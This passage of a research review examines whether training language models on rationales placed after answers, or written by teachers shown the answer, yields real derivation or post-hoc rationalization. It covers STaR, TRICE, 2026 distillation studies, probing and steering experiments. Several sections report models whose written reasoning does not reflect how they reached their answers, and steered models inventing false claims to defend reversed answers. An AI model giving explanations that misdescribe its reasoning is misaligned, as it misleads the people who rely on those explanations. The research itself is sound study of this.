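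A more informative control, also missing from Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, would use justifications from other problems. The model would read a problem and its correct answer, with the answer excluded from the loss, then train on a justification for a different problem from the same collection. If accuracy rose as much as with matching justifications, the gain would come from general adaptation. If only matching justifications helped, their content would matter, but the network might still have learned it through weights shared between positions. To isolate pre-caching, one could block the gradient from the justification into the hidden states at earlier positions, as Wu and colleagues did in their myopic networks. Any gain that remained could not come from training those states to prepare for the justification.

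In *Show Me How It's Done*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters on synthetic nested expressions, such as the smallest of 5, 20 and (the largest of 12, 26 and a further expression). Trained on answers alone, every size got about 65 per cent right. When the targets showed the working from the innermost bracket outwards and ended with "Final answer: 5", the three larger models reached 97 to nearly 100 per cent. On expressions made up only of sums in which just the last digit counts, the same three models rose from about 11 per cent, roughly chance, to at least 98 per cent.

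Those targets put the explanation first, so the gains come from writing out the steps and are not evidence about justifications placed after the answer. The task would still suit a test of such justifications, because answer-only training stalls at 65 per cent, which leaves room for improvement, and a program can generate the steps exactly. An experimenter could train a model on answers until it stalled, then continue training two copies on new expressions with the answer masked. One copy would get the correct steps for each expression, and the other would get the steps for a different expression. If the first copy then answered more new expressions correctly than the second without writing anything first, and lost that advantage when the gradient was blocked, that would be good evidence for pre-caching.

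## Explanations written by a teacher that was shown the answer

Sin and colleagues showed their models each answer, had them justify it, and then trained them on the justification placed after the answer. Researchers often place such rationales before the answer. In the carpet problem, a teacher that already knows the answer might write "Jesse needs 149 more square feet, because the floor covers 165 and she has 16". As with the baseball rationale, the student then has to produce the answer directly from the question, even though the explanation is placed before the answer.

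### Giving the model the answer when it fails

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such rationales to train a model on its own reasoning. They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to write a rationale and an answer for each training question. They kept the rationales that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model for the next round. This loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts provide no training signal.

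To get past that point, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each question it had failed and asked for a rationale in the same style as before. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint marked "grocery cart" as correct. If the new rationale ended in the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had worked it out unaided. They call this step rationalization. The term refers to how the text was written, and a student trained on it may or may not learn to justify guesses.

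On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 60.0 per cent after training on answers alone, 68.8 with the loop, and 72.5 with the loop and hints. On GSM8K, the figures were 5.8, 10.1 and 10.7. Hinted rationales covered only 0.5 per cent of the GSM8K training questions, so this result provides little evidence about hints in mathematics. On addition, hints let the model learn sums of several lengths at once. Without them, it generally did poorly on *n*-digit sums until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

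A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Some rationales with correct answers consisted only of the claims that the right option must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it. Sampling more varied rationales instead of giving hints produced more rationales that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

Avoiding hints altogether also has a drawback. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. It used only reasoning that the model had written without hints and that had led to the right decision, and it applied the loss only to the decision. The model did not improve, because these examples covered only cases it could already handle.

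### Two senses of conditioning on the answer

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, worked out from probability theory which rationales a model should train on. Their method, TRICE, treats the rationale as an unobserved step between question and answer. The probability of the right answer is then a sum over every rationale the model might write. If the rationale fully determines the answer, the gradient is

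∇ log *p*(*y* | *q*) = Σ*r* *p*(*r* | *q*, *y*) ∇ log *p*(*r* | *q*)

So the model should train on rationales drawn from *p*(*r* | *q*, *y*), which does condition on the answer. But this distribution consists of the rationales the model would write from the question alone, with those that reach a wrong answer removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. Suppose that in 100 attempts at the carpet problem without seeing the answer, a model multiplies 11 by 15 correctly in 30, adds 150 and 15 in 10, and goes wrong in 60. Then three quarters of the training rationales should use the multiplication. Sampling from the question alone and discarding the failures gives that mixture. Putting the answer in the prompt gives a different one, with openings such as "Jesse needs 149" that the model would rarely write from the question alone.

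TRICE uses hints only to get started. It stores one rationale for each question, at first from a prompt that may include the answer. Each time the question comes up in training, the current model writes a new rationale without the hint, which replaces the stored one if its answer is right. A replacement takes 1/*p*(*y* | *q*) visits on average, or ten for a question that the model solves one time in ten. Hinted rationales therefore disappear quickly on easy questions but can remain much longer on hard ones.

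Phan and colleagues describe STaR as a biased version of the same calculation, which gives too little weight to hard questions when the hinted attempt fails. They report that TRICE did better than STaR on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, and better than fine-tuning on human-written rationales. TRICE also learns from wrong rationales by making them less probable, so the comparison with STaR does not isolate the effect of the hints.

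### One generator, one filter and two prompts

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of showing the teacher the answer. (This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who trained small networks to add.) The teacher, Qwen3-8B, which writes long reasoning before it answers, produced reasoning for mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem. The other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.

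The researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer, and only the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced such reasoning. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on the reasoning from each prompt, making one pass through the data in batches of 48, which is only about 20 updates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | After answer-blind reasoning | After answer-conditioned reasoning | Loss in points |
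|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school problems | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva, graduate-level science and mathematics | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, a harder mathematics contest | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

Before training, the model scored 95.2 on MATH-500. Training on the answer-blind reasoning left that score roughly unchanged, so almost the whole gap comes from the answer-shown reasoning making the model worse. Scores did not fall on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, but they fell by about 20 points on the hardest two. The AIME set has only 60 problems, but scores there fell by at least 26 points in every run.

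The answer-conditioned texts were usually shorter, by about 5,800 characters on average. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind text to the length of the answer-conditioned text it was paired with, keeping the correct answer. A student trained on the shortened texts scored 95.0, so length does not explain the loss.

A study that tests only answer-conditioned reasoning could miss the problem, because training on it can still improve a weaker starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6 per cent on MATH-500 to 82.4 after training on its own answer-conditioned reasoning, but to 89.7 after training on its answer-blind reasoning.

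### Stating the answer before finding it

The answer-conditioned prompt both revealed the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. To separate these two effects, the researchers kept the answer in the prompt and changed the request. When they told the teacher to derive the result from scratch and give the answer only at the end, the student's score rose from 78.9 to 90.7, recovering nearly three quarters of the loss. Two more neutral prompts, labelled "final-check" and "out-of-band", raised it to 93.7 and 94.3.

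Most of the drop in score therefore came from asking the teacher to argue towards a known answer. Just seeing the answer seems to have lowered the score by about a point. That estimate is rough because the students for the two neutral prompts trained with a slightly different memory-saving method. A single answer-blind run with that method scored 96.2.

The researchers also measured the early-answer rate, the share of reasoning texts that state the final answer in their first fifth. It was 26.6 per cent for the answer-blind texts, 36.0 per cent with the instruction to derive first, and 47.4 per cent for the answer-conditioned texts. The answer appeared within the first 1,000 characters in 42 per cent of the answer-conditioned texts and 12 per cent of the answer-blind ones. A model that wasn't shown the answer can also state it early, for example when it solves the problem quickly and spends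 the rest of the text checking.

They then split the answer-conditioned texts by how early the answer appeared in them and trained a separate student on each group. Early answers might be more common on certain kinds of problem, so they also trained students on the answer-blind texts for the same two sets of problems. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy from one training run.

| Problems, grouped by their answer-conditioned text | Answer-blind texts | Answer-conditioned texts | Loss in points |
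|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early (438) | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| Answer stated later or never (497) | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

Averaged over three runs, the loss was 16.9 points larger for the early group. Dropping the early-answer texts would therefore reverse much of the loss, but not all of it.

Finally, the researchers deleted from each of the 438 early texts the one line that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4 per cent of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2 to 88.8. Some of that rise may be luck, since the student scored 66.0 and 71.8 in two other runs of the same training with the line left in.

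Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to the teacher arguing backward from the answer instead of searching for it, which makes its texts poor examples for a student that has to search. The deletion suggests a narrower explanation, because removing one line should not have left such usable training data if whole texts had been backward arguments. Much of the remaining text may have been sound working, and most of the harm may have come from the deleted line, which gave the answer before any working supported it. To predict that line, the student has to answer a competition problem almost straight from the question, as in answer-first training, and it may simply learn to guess at that point.

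One could test this by keeping the line in the text but masking its loss. If the damage disappeared, practice at guessing would be the cause. If the damage remained, the student would more likely be learning to write steps that depend on an answer already stated.

The researchers also describe the answer-conditioned texts as off-policy, meaning that they come from a distribution the student cannot follow without the answer. Text that merely differs from the student's own writing does much less harm. Answer-blind reasoning by GLM-Z1-9B, a model from another family, left Qwen3-8B at 93.0 per cent, while GLM's answer-conditioned reasoning brought it down to 82.8 per cent.

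### The habit in the student's own answers

When the trained students worked on MATH-500 problems without seeing the answers, the early-answer rate was 48.7 per cent for the student trained on answer-conditioned texts, 36.5 per cent for the one trained on answer-blind texts, and 38.7 per cent for the original model. On the 387 problems that all three models solved, the two students still differed by 9.4 points. Part of this difference comes from length, because the answer-conditioned student's texts were about 29 per cent longer and so had more room for an answer in their first fifth. Measuring the rate over a fixed number of characters instead of the first fifth reduced the difference on problems of matched difficulty to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

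The answer-conditioned student stated its final answer early in 74 per cent of its wrong responses and 45 per cent of its correct ones. This is consistent with rationalization, but the evidence is weak because hard problems may lead any model to guess early.

The student also gave no usable answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4 per cent of problems, compared with 0.4 per cent for the answer-blind student. On problems that both students answered, the answer-blind student was 9.5 points more accurate, so wrong answers account for somewhat more than half of the loss.

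### Predicting the loss in eight models

The researchers repeated the experiment with seven more models, each trained on its own reasoning. They compared the loss with the increase in the early-answer rate when the model was shown the answer. This increase can be measured before training.

| Model | Rise in early-answer rate (points) | MATH-500 after answer-blind texts | After answer-conditioned texts | Loss in points |
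|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

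The two quantities have a correlation of 0.96 (95 per cent interval 0.79 to 0.99). For four of the models, the researchers recorded a prediction before evaluating the trained students. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points and the actual loss was 17.6. The largest miss was for Qwen3-1.7B, with a predicted loss of 24.4 points and an actual loss of 29.8. All four predictions were too low, but within the stated margin of about nine points.

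The last row is weak evidence that answer-conditioned text can be harmless, because each kind of training reduced the model's score from 77.8 to about 65. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise in early answers and would have been a demanding test, but both of its students' scores fell below 5 per cent.

The loss also occurs when the teacher and student are different models, as in distillation. Qwen3-8B scored 94.0 after training on reasoning that Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote without seeing the answer, and 79.2 after training on reasoning it wrote with the answer shown. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's texts, the loss averaged 6.9 points, but the three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2. The effect is therefore hardest to measure in a student about as small as those in the 2024 order comparisons.

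In a version of the STaR recipe, Qwen3-8B was shown the answer only for problems it had failed. Adding the explanations it then wrote, which made up 45.8 per cent of the training set, lowered its score from 95.2 to 91.2. The same step had helped GPT-J in 2022, but GPT-J's clear gain was on multiple-choice commonsense questions, and it was a much weaker model with more to learn from extra examples.

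In programming, the answer was a reference solution. The student scored 68.3 per cent on the MBPP+ set of Python problems after training on reasoning written without seeing the solution, and 58.8 per cent after training on reasoning written with the solution in view, even though every program in both training sets had passed its tests.

### No loss on multiple choice

Both students scored close to the original model on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, and the differences between the two students were small enough to be due to chance. Because these tests are multiple-choice, Lee and colleagues conclude that answer-conditioned reasoning does harm only when the model has to derive its answer instead of choosing an option.

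However, the students in these tests had trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that the damage did not spread from mathematical reasoning to multiple-choice questions. The tests did not include students trained on answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions. The original model's 54.9 per cent on MMLU is also low for a model that scores 95 on MATH-500, so it may have been answering with little written reasoning. If so, the early-answer habit had little chance to do harm in this test.

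The researchers list other limits, including the use of 935 mathematics problems and one model family at a time, and the small sample of eight models for the prediction. Results from a single training run are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. The researchers also say the code result was not controlled for length, but an appendix reports such a control, with 70.7 per cent for shortened answer-blind texts and 59.2 per cent for answer-conditioned ones.

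### Was the explanation-first order handicapped?

Both 2024 distillation studies that favoured the answer-first order showed the teacher the correct answer. Chen and colleagues did this to reduce small errors in the rationales and make them agree with the answers. Asking the teacher why the given answer is correct is closer to the harmful request in the 2026 experiment than to the instruction to derive first.

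This could have put only one of the two orders at a disadvantage. The table compares what the writer and the student can see when each begins the rationale.

| | Answer-blind rationale | Answer-conditioned rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation-first target** | Both have only the question | The writer has the answer, the student does not |
| **Answer-first target** | The student has the answer, the writer did not | Both have the question and the answer |

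The 2024 studies compared the two cells on the right. Their answer-first students learned to write explanations from the same information the teacher had, while their explanation-first students had to imitate explanations based on an answer they had not yet produced. On this reading, the answer-first lead is partly due to the choice of explanations.

Wadhwa and colleagues' explanation-first students beat students trained on bare answers on all three data sets, but this doesn't rule out a handicap from showing the teacher the answer. A student can gain from such a teacher's explanations and still miss most of the possible benefit, as the DeepSeek model did when it rose from 79.6 to 82.4 but could have reached 89.7.

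The other reading is that the handicap was small and the order itself made the difference. Many of the questions in both studies are multiple-choice and need few reasoning steps, and explaining first can reduce accuracy on such questions even without fine-tuning. *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 scored 80.6 per cent on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly, 80.8 when it answered and then explained, and 73.7 when it explained first. On OpenBookQA, the scores were 83.0, 83.4 and 72.6. GPT-3 had not trained on a teacher's rationales for these tests, so answer-conditioned training data cannot explain the losses of about 7 and 10 points.

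The handicap is therefore not needed to explain why answer-first did better on commonsense questions. It is a more plausible explanation for the arithmetic sets in the 12-data-set comparison, where the student has to derive the answer. It may also be part of why T5-Large did much better on SVAMP in the experiment whose teacher worked from the question alone.

### Crossing the order with the writer's knowledge

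Training students on all four combinations in the table could settle this. Li and colleagues (not the group that trained the T5-Large just mentioned) nearly did this in 2022. They had GPT-3 write one set of rationales from the question alone, discarded those with wrong answers, and had it write another set with the correct answer shown. They then trained the student, T5-base, on two tasks at once: giving only the answer, and giving an explanation before the answer, after it or without it. The table averages accuracy over CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, with five training runs for each.

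| Second task | Answer-blind rationales | Answer-conditioned rationales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Explanation only | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Answer, then explanation | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| Explanation, then answer | 61.6% | 61.7% |

Every version with explanations beat training on answers alone, by 1.2 to 1.8 points. Neither the order nor whether the teacher had seen the answer made a clear difference. Putting the explanation first scored 0.5 points higher than putting the answer first when the teacher had not seen the answer, and 0.2 points higher when it had. The smaller lead is consistent with the idea that showing the teacher the answer handicaps explanation-first training, but individual scores varied by up to two points between runs. Average scores were similar when the teacher was shown the answer only for questions that GPT-3 had failed.

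The design could not have detected the handicap described above, because the researchers always tested the student on the bare-answer task. An explanation-first student never had to write an explanation and then rely on it. The results therefore cover only how explanations affect immediate answers, and they fit the view that explanations enrich the training signal wherever they are placed. The answer-blind set was also smaller, because questions that GPT-3 got wrong had no explanation.

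A full test would use one teacher and keep only the questions it answered correctly under both prompts, as in the 2026 experiment. The explanation-first students would write their explanations before answering, and the answer-first students would stop at the answer. Comparing both with a student trained only on answers would show whether either order helped. The experimenter would count replies with no answer separately, so that unfinished replies were not mistaken for reasoning errors.

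With *E* for explanation-first accuracy and *A* for answer-first accuracy, the quantity of interest is

(*E*(blind) − *A*(blind)) − (*E*(conditioned) − *A*(conditioned))

If showing the teacher the answer had hurt the explanation-first students, this would be well above zero, mainly because *E* rose with answer-blind rationales. If the order alone were responsible, it would be near zero. The experiment should include both commonsense questions and multi-step word problems, because based on the 2026 results, the value should be large only for the word problems. The students would also have to be large enough to solve some of those problems in writing, or every combination would score too low to compare.

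## Probing trained models for derivation or rationalization

Comparing accuracy can show that one kind of training data works better than another, but not how a student reaches its answers. To find that out, researchers measure or alter what happens inside the network, or change the text it reads. Most of this work concerns models that reason in writing before they answer. It is still relevant to students that answer first, because it shows which measurements can distinguish derivation from guessing.

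### Four tools

| Tool | What the experimenter does | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Stops the model before or during its reasoning, adds "The answer is" and records the probability of each option | The model already favours the answer it will eventually give | Whether it derived that answer or guessed it |
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict the answer, or an intermediate value, from a hidden state | The state contains information about that value | Whether the network uses the information |
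| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes | The direction affects the answer | Whether it represents the answer, a related concept or a bias towards one word |
| Editing the rationale | Removes or falsifies written steps, then lets the model answer | The answer depends on the text | Whether it depends on the reasoning or on an answer stated there |

High confidence in an answer before any reasoning shows when the student reached the answer, but not how. The student could be equally confident whether it derived, recalled or guessed the answer. The layer readings by Wadhwa and colleagues have the same limitation.

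A model's output can also start to favor an answer before its internal representation settles on one. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a persistent gap of this kind in models whose intermediate steps are hidden states instead of words.

Tests that edit a model's reasoning can mislead when the text states the answer. Garcia stopped models after each step of their own reasoning and found that accuracy started at about 5 per cent of its final level and rose as the steps accumulated. But when the same models read a completed chain of reasoning, they mostly copied the stated answer. A step may therefore have been necessary when the model wrote it, even if falsifying it in the finished chain doesn't change the model's answer.

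### A medical student that reasons first

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, used answer probabilities to test whether distillation had taught a student to pick an answer first and justify it afterwards. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for questions from MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. The reasoning came before the answer. If the student was nevertheless choosing first, they expected three things:

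1. The student would give a high probability to its eventual answer before writing any reasoning.
2. That answer would become the clear favourite early and remain so.
3. Its probability would not drop much along the way.

One experiment had the model write a full reply, then cut the reply off after each step and measured the probabilities of the four answer letters. It tracked the option the model eventually chose, correct or not, and counted the answer as settled once that option led the runner-up by a wide margin at that step and every later one.

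| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average step at which the answer settled | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability of the eventual answer during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Share of steps that correct or backtrack | 6.8% | 8.2% |

All three predictions failed, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the student's reasoning is not just a rationalization of an answer it had already chosen. The comparison shows that distillation did not strengthen any habit of rationalizing, but it is weaker evidence that the habit is absent. A probability of 0.64 is far above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and on average the answer still settled within two steps. The averages may combine questions the student can answer immediately with others it has to work through. The student was also trained to answer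 only after reasoning, which could make it less confident when forced to answer at once.

The audit's main finding is that more of the model's steps were judged wrong after distillation, even though its answers were more accurate. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 76.3 per cent with one reply per question, and from 74.7 to 84.4 per cent with a majority vote over 64 replies. Another language model judged each step separately, and the share it judged wrong rose from 30.6 to 50.3 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the teacher. Even on the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, that share rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent.

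The absolute figures depend on the judge. With a different judging model, the rise was 9.7 to 17.3 per cent, but there was an increase with every judge. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source rejected 27.4 per cent of the original model's steps, 40.7 per cent of the student's and 2.4 per cent of the teacher's.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from close decisions. The majority vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of those 159, the correct option had already been the original model's second choice. The student could therefore improve its answers without learning to write sound reasons for them, which fits the view that rationales enrich the training signal. However, a student can also reach the right option by reasoning through a false claim, and the audit measured whether the steps were true, not whether the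 answer depended on them.

The share of wrong steps did not rise on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations. Mistral-7B, which began with much lower accuracy on MedQA, improved in both accuracy and step quality. Jiang and colleagues think the risk arises when a short answer places few constraints on a long explanation and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style. They trained no answer-first student, so their results do not show whether putting the answer first would have produced better or worse explanations.

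### Answers settled before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the hidden state just before the reasoning starts. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion about the order of objects follows from the premises.

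Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the hidden state at the final colon for 500 questions, averaged the states separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

**w** = **μ**(yes) − **μ**(no)

They then scored new questions by how closely the model's hidden states pointed in direction **w**. The table reports the AUC, the chance that a question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no". A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The other columns show how much written reasoning raised accuracy, and how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or a misleading version. All figures are averages over the five models.

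| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning, in points | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.910 | 9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 | 6% | 32% |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began on tasks where reasoning didn't improve accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where written steps helped most. On anachronisms, the models did almost as well without reasoning, yet misleading reasoning usually changed their answer. Later text can therefore change an answer even when a probe can find it early.

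The removal results depend on how researchers ask for an immediate answer. When they removed the reasoning from 50 of Qwen 2.5 3B's replies on logical deduction, the model kept its answer every time. But it scored 83.2 per cent with reasoning and only 72.4 per cent when told to answer without it, so some answers should have changed. The difference may be due to the worked examples in the prompt, which still contained reasoning in the removal test but not in the test that told the model to answer without it.

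Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction **w** affects the answer by adding multiples of it to the hidden states while the model wrote its reply. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to **w**. Steering along **w** reversed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models. The random vectors reversed up to about half the answers, as expected if a strong disturbance reduces a model to guessing between yes and no.

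Some steered models generated false claims to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. In a sample of 200 reversed answers, a judging model classed 47 as valid arguments from false premises, 40 as true premises with an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. Only the first group, fewer than a quarter of the sample, defended a wrong answer coherently, which is what the word "rationalization" suggests.

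The researchers steered the model at every position after the prompt, including the one where it writes its answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may therefore be a direct push towards "yes" or "no". Switching the steering off before the answer would show whether the change persists through the reasoning.

A model may compute its early answer on these tasks rather than guess it. For example, recognizing that an iPhone does not belong in 1945 takes little computation, and a network could do it properly in one pass. The researchers converted the probe directions into words and found general concepts such as "impossible" more often than answer labels.

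The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Probe AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering had barely more effect than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that such training makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning, but they tested only one reasoning model.

### Training on the decision alone

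Mendi and Bent's task is to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They compared two models, one that reasons and one trained to decide immediately. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two possible decisions.

| Qwen3-8B | Decides immediately | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| After training on decisions alone | 0.620 | 0.367 |

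Training on the decision alone produced the best classifier but suppressed the model's reasoning. Prompting it to reason, or starting the reasoning for it, lowered its score. The damage may be smaller in larger models. Before training, Qwen3-30B scored 0.494 when it reasoned first. After the same training, it scored 0.562 when it reasoned first and 0.713 when it decided immediately.

The researchers also probed for the decision and compared each probe with a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. This comparison, which Cox and colleagues did not report, guards against mistaking a decision that is easy to predict for one the model has already made. Before the original model began reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.664, barely above the word classifier's 0.631. It stayed at about that level for three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 by the end. On longer conversations,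 the probe predicted the decision before the reasoning somewhat better than the word classifier did.

For the model trained on decisions, the probe's AUC was 0.997 immediately before the model answered, compared with 0.621 for the word classifier. Any model about to write an answer must have the information for it in its hidden state, whether it derives, remembers or guesses the answer. Probing an answer-first student for its answer therefore tells us almost nothing about how it reached that answer, so a useful probe has to look for the steps of a derivation.

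### Looking for the steps

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, probed for every intermediate value in problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each value, position and layer. If acc(*t*, *l*, *v*) is a probe's accuracy for value *v* at position *t* and layer *l*, the moment the value becomes available is

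*t*\*(*v*) = min { *t* : max*ₗ* acc(*t*, *l*, *v*) > 0.9 }

The written reasoning starts at *t* = 0, so a negative *t* would mean that the model had worked out the value while reading the question.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the reasoning was 50.5 per cent accurate for B, which takes one addition, and 17.9 per cent accurate for A, which takes two. Six of the nine models had almost exactly the same figure for A, which suggests that the probe was only predicting the most common digit. During the reasoning, probes for both values were at least 93 per cent accurate in every model. Altering hidden states in the reasoning could change the final answer, but altering those in the question did not. Unlike the yes-or-no judgements, these answers were not determined before the reasoning. However, the models could write down their steps, so the experiment does not show what they would have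 done if they had to answer immediately.

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, forced models to answer immediately. A typical problem gives E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5 and A = B − 1, and asks for A. Every value lies between 0 and 19, so a random guess is right 5 per cent of the time. Yu prompted Qwen2.5-72B to answer directly, and also tested a Mistral 7B that had learned to do so through Deng and colleagues' method of gradually removing written steps. The table gives accuracy with the equations in the order above and in reverse.

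| Number of steps | Mistral, trained | Mistral, equations reversed | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, equations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 99.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 83.2% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 65.2% | 14.9% |

Yu probed the hidden state at the last token before the answer. In the trained Mistral, the intermediate values appeared one after another from lower to higher layers, as latent derivation predicts. The second value began to appear at about layer 20 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step ones. With five steps, the model had too few layers to finish the derivation.

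In Qwen, the probes found the first value and the final answer but hardly any of the values between them. Yu suspects that the model guesses from experience, but this would not easily explain its 65 per cent accuracy on five-step problems. Qwen may instead have worked out each value as it read the equation and stored it at that position, where a probe of the last token would miss it. Reversing the order of the equations would prevent this, because each equation would then refer to a value the model had not yet read. Accuracy did drop sharply when the order was reversed. A failed probe shows only that a value is not readable in that place and form.

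Two studies of models trained to reason in hidden states have also found intermediate values. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) could read the middle value of a two-step problem before the model gave its answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) recovered the correct steps when models answered correctly, but less readily when they answered wrongly. This difference matters because a value that is equally easy to recover whether the answer is right or wrong probably does not determine the answer.

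### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have looked for intermediate steps in students trained on answer-first data. The closest is the one on the trained Mistral, which learned from written steps placed before the answer. The measurement could work as follows:

1. Fine-tune two copies of one model on the same problems, one copy on bare answers and the other on answers followed by rationales. Choose problems that the bare-answer student sometimes gets right.
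2. Have both students answer new problems and stop. Probe for each intermediate value at every position up to the answer.
3. Probe for a value that the question defines but the answer does not need. Kudo and colleagues included such values, and no probe found them more than 44 per cent of the time. If a probe finds unneeded values as easily as needed ones, it may be doing the calculation itself.
4. Replace the part of the hidden state that represents an intermediate value with the corresponding part from another problem, as in the test proposed earlier for the carpet problem, and see whether the answer changes to match.

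The replacement is essential for an answer-first student, because training on the rationale can lead the network to represent 165 before the answer without teaching it to use that number there. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a probe tests whether a model represents information, not whether the model uses it.

### Accurate explanations that come too late to be causes

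Editing an answer-first rationale cannot change the answer, because the answer has already been written. The same is true of any steps that an explanation-first student writes after stating its answer early, a habit that some students learn from teachers who had seen the answer. These explanations can still be accurate, just as someone who adds up a bill mentally can correctly describe the calculation afterward. An explanation is accurate if it matches the steps that the network carried out.

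Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested for a weaker connection. They trained T5 models with 220 million parameters to give an answer and then an explanation, using human-written explanations for natural language inference and CommonsenseQA. In one test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's representation of the question. The quality of both answers and explanations stayed steady at low noise and dropped sharply at about the same noise level. In the other, they identified the words that mattered most to the answer, masked them, and retrained the model. This made the explanations worse than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanations likewise reduced the accuracy of the answers.

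Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A student that merely associates "empty-handed" with contradictions could have both. Heavy noise obscures the question, which the student needs for both its answer and its explanation. Masking "empty-handed" removes both the cue for its guess and a word it needs for its explanation. The tests can detect an explanation that has little to do with the answer, but not one that misdescribes how the student reached it.

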